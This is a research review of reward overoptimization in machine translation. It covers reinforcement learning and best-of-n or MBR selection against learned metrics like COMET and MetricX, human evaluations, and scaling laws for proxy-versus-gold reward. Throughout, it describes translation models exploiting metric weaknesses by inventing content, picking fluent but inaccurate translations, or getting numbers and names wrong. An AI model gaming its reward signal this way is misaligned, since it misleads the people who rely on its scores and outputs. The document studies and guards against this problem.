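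Each round in RIVAL has two steps. First, the current translation model produces new translations, and the reward model learns to score GPT-4o's versions above them. Some output from earlier rounds stays in the training data. Second, the translation model trains against the updated reward model, using GRPO. If the translation model has learned to invent content, those translations appear among the low-ranked examples in the next round, and the reward model can learn to penalize the invented content without anyone writing a rule.

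With GPT-4o as the judge, the average score on subtitles was 3.26 after the first round, 3.68 after the second and 3.53 after the third, compared with 3.46 for SFT. Retraining therefore helped, but the third round lost some of the gain. COMET-Kiwi scores didn't reflect this decline and rose slightly in the third round. GPT-4o's scores should also be read with some caution, because GPT-4o wrote the translations that the model was learning to match.

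Li and colleagues suggest that preferences alone leave the translation model too much freedom. For news translation, they also trained the reward model to predict BLEU. Without this addition, BLEU for English to Chinese fell from 33.3 to 30.1 over three rounds, while COMET-Kiwi rose from 69.6 to 71.9. With it, BLEU rose from 34.8 to 39.4 and COMET-Kiwi from 69.1 to 72.6. They attribute the split between the metrics in the first case to freer translation that preserved the meaning. That may be right, but a neural metric and word overlap also diverged in this way in WALAR's ablation, where the researchers blamed added content.

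Fixed reward models also differ in how robust they are. In *GRRM* (2026), one learned reward model led to severe failures, especially in translation out of English, whether or not the translation model reasoned before it answered. Another, which judges candidates relative to each other, gave better results than BLEURT on most benchmarks.

### Rules or adaptation?

Fixed rules take little compute and work very well against the errors they target. RAFT+ recovered up to 26 BLEURT points, and WALAR's language check cut wrong-language output from 92% to 4%. But someone has to notice an error before writing a rule for it, and a new rule can create a new exploit, as the alignment score did.

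Retraining can correct errors that nobody has listed, but it takes more resources. RIVAL needs translations from a stronger system to train its reward model, so it loses much of QE's advantage of not needing reference translations. The reward model also learns to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from Qwen's, which isn't quite the same as distinguishing good translations from bad ones. It may penalize harmless differences in style, and it isn't trained to penalize mistakes that both models make.

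WALAR, RIVAL and TranslateGemma all balance a learned score with a measure of how closely the translation's words match the source or another translation. This makes it harder to raise the reward with text unrelated to the source, though it may also discourage good free translations.

Neither *Mending the Holes* nor Li and colleagues compare rules with retraining on the same model, so it isn't clear how much retraining would add once the simple checks are in place. The two can be combined, since a system that retrains its reward model can still reject output in the wrong language. A language detector can usually catch that error, so there seems little reason to train a 72-billion-parameter model to do it.

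## Does picking among finished translations carry the same risk?

QE reranking and MBR decoding choose among translations that a model has already produced. The model doesn't change, so an error can't spread from one training batch to the next. But with more candidates, the metric is more likely to overrate a bad one. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024), Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag found that choosing translations with a single metric greatly improved their scores on that metric but generally didn't improve the translations themselves.

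### What human raters found

Kovacs and colleagues sampled 128 translations of each source from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, then used each of many metrics to select one. They used reranking for the QE models and MBR decoding for the reference-based metrics. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next word. Reranking with MetricX-QE, the reference-free version of MetricX, cut the average MetricX-QE error score by 70%, from 1.16 to 0.349.

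Human raters then used MQM to mark errors in translations of 400 segments for each of six language pairs. The same rater scored every system's translation of a given segment, so differences in strictness between raters couldn't favour a system. The table gives the average human error scores, where lower is better.

| Language pair | Greedy decoding | Reranking with MetricX-QE | MBR decoding with MetricX | Ensemble of metrics |
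|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 2.22 | 2.32 | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| Chinese to English | 2.56 | 3.05 | 3.15 | 2.49 |
| English to Swahili | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.75 |
| English to Hausa | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 0.85 |
| English to Hindi | 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| English to Malayalam | 1.74 | 2.60 | 1.70 | 1.31 |
| All | 1.52 | 1.77 | 1.59 | 1.27 |

Reranking with MetricX-QE made the translations significantly worse overall, which is overoptimization in the strict sense. However, Kovacs and colleagues didn't collect human ratings for smaller sets, so choosing among 8 candidates might still have helped.

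The damage was mostly to accuracy. With MetricX-QE, the part of the human score that counts accuracy errors rose from 0.80 to 1.06, while the part for style, terminology and local conventions fell from 0.43 to 0.38. In one example, a Chinese seller says that an order hasn't been sent yet but can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL, a large version of xCOMET, both selected a translation in which the item isn't in stock yet. The translation reads well, but the rater gave it 10 points for accuracy errors. Kovacs and colleagues point out that MBR decoding with MetricX compares candidates only with each other, so it can favour a fluent mistake that many of them share.

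Other metrics didn't reveal the problem. XCOMET-XXL and three versions of COMET-Kiwi all scored the MetricX-QE selections above greedy decoding. Metric bias is how much a metric overstates the real gain when that metric or a similar one was used to select the outputs. Here the real gain was negative, so the bias was larger than the reported improvement.

### Why earlier studies found real gains

These results conflict with earlier human evaluations. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2022) used MBR decoding with several metrics. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) reports that human raters in that study preferred the translations chosen with BLEURT to those from beam search, a standard way to search for a highly probable translation. Finkelstein and colleagues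 also modestly improved human MQM scores by fine-tuning a model on its own QE-selected output.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that translation models have since become too good to gain much from this kind of selection. Gemini's greedy output had fewer errors overall than the human reference translations, which scored 1.80. If earlier gains came mainly from better fluency and style, a model that is already fluent has less to gain, while the metric's mistakes about accuracy still do harm. This explanation seems plausible, but they didn't test it by applying the same selection to a weaker model. They did check whether unfamiliar kinds of text, such as speech transcripts and social media posts, could explain the result, and found no clear pattern.

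### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich used MBR decoding to look for errors that COMET tolerates. They sampled 100 translations of each sentence between English and German and used each of several metrics to select one. In one source sentence, a musician left his band in 1970, but the translation selected with COMET had him leaving in 1980.

They then checked numbers across the whole test set. After they removed false alarms, 4.4% of numbers were wrong in the translations selected with BLEU and 4.6% in those selected with chrF++. The figure was 7.2% for a COMET model trained on direct assessments and 16.6% for one trained to predict MQM scores. Training a metric on MQM's finer-grained human annotations therefore doesn't guarantee that it is safer to optimise.

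Amrhein and Sennrich measured the weakness directly by altering correct translations and recording how much the COMET score fell. Altering a number lowered the score by 0.037 on average, a name by 0.068 and an ordinary noun by 0.232. These scores came from comparing the translations with sampled ones, which may themselves contain errors. When human references replaced the samples, altering a noun still lowered the score about five times as much as altering a number.

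Selection exposes this weakness because sampled translations contain more such errors than beam search output. If the metric fails to reject them, the final translation can be worse than the one the system would have produced without selection.

Retraining COMET helped only partly. Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 examples with corrupted numbers or names to some 640,000 original ones, and gave the corrupted examples lower scores. For English to German, the score for how well names in the selected translations matched the reference then rose from 54.2 to 60.5, but beam search reached 70.0. They suspect that the language model inside COMET represents different numbers, or different rare names, in very similar ways, which fine-tuning may not easily undo.

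These experiments used COMET with references and covered only English and German, so they don't show how sensitive COMET-QE is. If COMET-QE has the same weakness, RAFT+'s checks wouldn't catch the resulting errors.

### Why a mixture of metrics helped

The ensemble in the table ranks the candidates on each of several metrics and picks the one with the best average rank. Its human error score was 1.27, significantly better than 1.52 for greedy decoding. For the message about the order, COMET-Kiwi and COMET both scored the out-of-stock version below the greedy translation, and the ensemble chose an accurate translation.

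The metrics need to make different mistakes for this to work. Kovacs and colleagues also tried a two-step method, in which MetricX-QE picks the best 32 candidates and MBR decoding with MetricX chooses among them. The human score was 1.53, no better than greedy decoding. With a broader mix of metrics in both steps, the score improved to 1.27. The short list also saves time, because MBR decoding needs 1,024 comparisons per metric for 32 candidates and 16,384 for 128.

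Measures of word overlap contributed little to the ensemble. Without them, the human score was 1.28. These measures help catch a collapse like the one in He et al.'s low-resource NLLB runs, but Gemini's candidates were mostly good translations, and choosing among those requires finer distinctions.

### How true quality changes under optimisation

To study the general problem, Gao and colleagues replaced human judgement with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the true quality of a language model's answers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised the language model's answers against a proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

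They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n selection, which samples n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. QE reranking is best-of-n selection with a QE model as the proxy. To measure how far optimisation had moved the distribution of answers, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, in units called nats. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

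best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β describes how strongly overoptimization erodes it. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. In the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at log d = α/β − 1.

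The KL divergence for best-of-n is usually calculated as

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives about 1.2 nats for n = 8 and 3.9 for n = 128. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gold score then peaks at 4 nats, or about 150 candidates. With 8 candidates it has already reached 80% of the peak. It doesn't fall back to its starting value until 16 nats, which would take about 24 million candidates.

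Gao and colleagues also compared two sizes of language model. The larger one gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. If translation behaves similarly, a better translation model would gain less from selection and be just as exposed to the metric's flaws, which would fit the disappointing results for Gemini.

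### Why one round is bounded

Best-of-n can output only what the original model samples, and it can make any particular output at most n times as likely. An error that appears in one sample in 10,000 can therefore appear in at most about 1.3% of the outputs selected from 128 candidates.

That limit offers little protection against more common errors. If an error appears in 1% of samples and the metric always ranks it first, the metric will pick it from a set of 128 candidates 72% of the time. Going from 8 candidates to 128 makes a rare error up to 16 times as likely to reach the output, while the potential benefit grows much more slowly. If quality is normally distributed and the metric ranks candidates perfectly, the best of 8 is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 128 is 2.6 above.

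Repeated training removes the limit, because each round samples from a model already trained on the previous selection. If the model exactly reproduced the selected distribution, two rounds of best-of-8 would be equivalent to one round of best-of-64, and k rounds to best-of-8ᵏ. Ten rounds, the number in He and colleagues' LLaMA runs, would be equivalent to choosing once among about a billion candidates, a distance of 19.8 nats. Actual fine-tuning reproduces the selected translations far less exactly, so the true distance must have been much smaller, but further rounds can keep increasing it.

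Reranking's smaller KL divergence does not show that it is safer than reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the answers and to overoptimize them, and they advise against comparing methods by KL divergence. When they compared the methods at the same proxy score, the results were more similar, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

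Gao et al.'s formulas are also untested on RAFT. He et al. measured metrics such as BLEURT, but not the KL divergence or a gold reward. In two of their runs with COMET-QE-DA, BLEURT rose and then fell, resembling Gao et al.'s curves. The run in which BLEURT fell from the start fits neither formula unless the peak came before the first measurement.

### Later work on these curves

The same pattern appears in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality with GPT-4's judgements and found that Gao et al.'s formula for reinforcement learning fitted well. Correcting for length in the training objective did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

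*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* relates the problem to the amount of data used to train the reward model. In its theoretical model, the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of human comparisons and p is the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. Beyond some distance, the data contain too little information to support further gains, and more optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

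The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the peak gold score grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Over that 500-fold increase in data, √log M grows by only 40%. More ratings should therefore make a QE model safer to optimise, but with steeply diminishing returns. For the smallest proxies, log M fitted about as well, so the exact form is uncertain. The experiments also used synthetic preferences and didn't train a policy, so they don't show how many rounds of RAFT a given QE model could support.

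Gao and colleagues also estimated the benefit of retraining the reward model during training, as RIVAL does. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, their formula predicts an additional gain of β · d · log k. Going from one stage to two would then help as much as going from two to four. They assumed that α and β stay the same at every stage, which may not hold in translation, since RIVAL lost some of its earlier gain in the third round.

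### Which judges remain useful?

Researchers often select translations with one metric and evaluate them with another. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, tested this on Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialised for translation. They sampled 20 candidates per sentence and used MBR decoding to select one. For English to Chinese, selecting with COMET had these effects:

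| Metric used to evaluate | Greedy decoding | MBR decoding with COMET |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 |
| COMET-Kiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 |
| xCOMET | 87.27 | 87.95 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 |
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 |

Evaluating the result with COMET-Kiwi, xCOMET and MetricX would have given three apparently independent confirmations of improvement. BLEURT and chrF indicate the opposite. But BLEURT isn't a dependable check on COMET, because it also showed an improvement from selection in the other three language directions, as COMET did.

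Language models used as judges had the same problem. For Chinese to English, Pombal and colleagues selected translations with Prometheus 2, a model trained to evaluate text. The average rating it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, and the rating from another language-model judge improved slightly, but COMET and chrF scores fell.

Using a metric to filter training data did less harm. When they trained a small model on data selected with COMET-Kiwi, it scored better on every metric they used than a model trained on a random sample. They didn't test repeated training on the outputs a metric scores highest, so this doesn't contradict He and colleagues' results.

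Metric bias can distort a public ranking, as it did in the 2024 WMT competition. *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* explains that the organisers combined MetricX and COMET-Kiwi because the two are built on different language models. A version of Tower-v2 that selected its output with COMET came first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but human evaluation did not confirm that ranking.

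Pombal and colleagues used the human ratings from that competition to test which metrics could rank the COMET-tuned system correctly. They scored each metric's agreement with human raters, accounting for both the ranking and its statistical confidence, with 1 as perfect agreement. When they compared Tower only with other strong systems, COMET scored 0.678, MetricX 0.652, COMET-Kiwi 0.648 and chrF 0.456. Switching to another neural metric therefore didn't help, and chrF did worst. A large fall in chrF is a good reason to inspect the translations, but a small difference is weak evidence of which of two good systems is better.

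Their own method, MintAdjust, estimates the COMET score a system would have received without the bias. It learns to predict COMET scores from other metrics' scores on translations that no metric selected, then applies that prediction to the tuned system. This raised agreement only to 0.685. In a comparison that also included weaker systems, a version trained on more systems and using only reference-based metrics reached 0.866, compared with 0.820 for one using only QE models. References seem to help even after optimisation, but human raters are still needed.

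WMT's organisers draw the same conclusion. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (August 2025) warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use QE reranking or MBR decoding, and said that human evaluation would replace it. For the official evaluation, professional annotators marked errors under MQM for two language pairs and used a related method, Error Span Annotation, for the rest (Kocmi, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

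When human evaluation is too expensive, the choice of automatic judge depends on whether the aim is to evaluate whole systems or individual segments. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that large language models did well at comparing whole systems, while reference-based metrics were better at judging individual segments. These are overall results, so they don't establish that either kind of judge stays reliable once a system has been tuned to that judge's scores. For a tuned system, it is safer to have people rate at least a sample of the output, including sentences with numbers and names.
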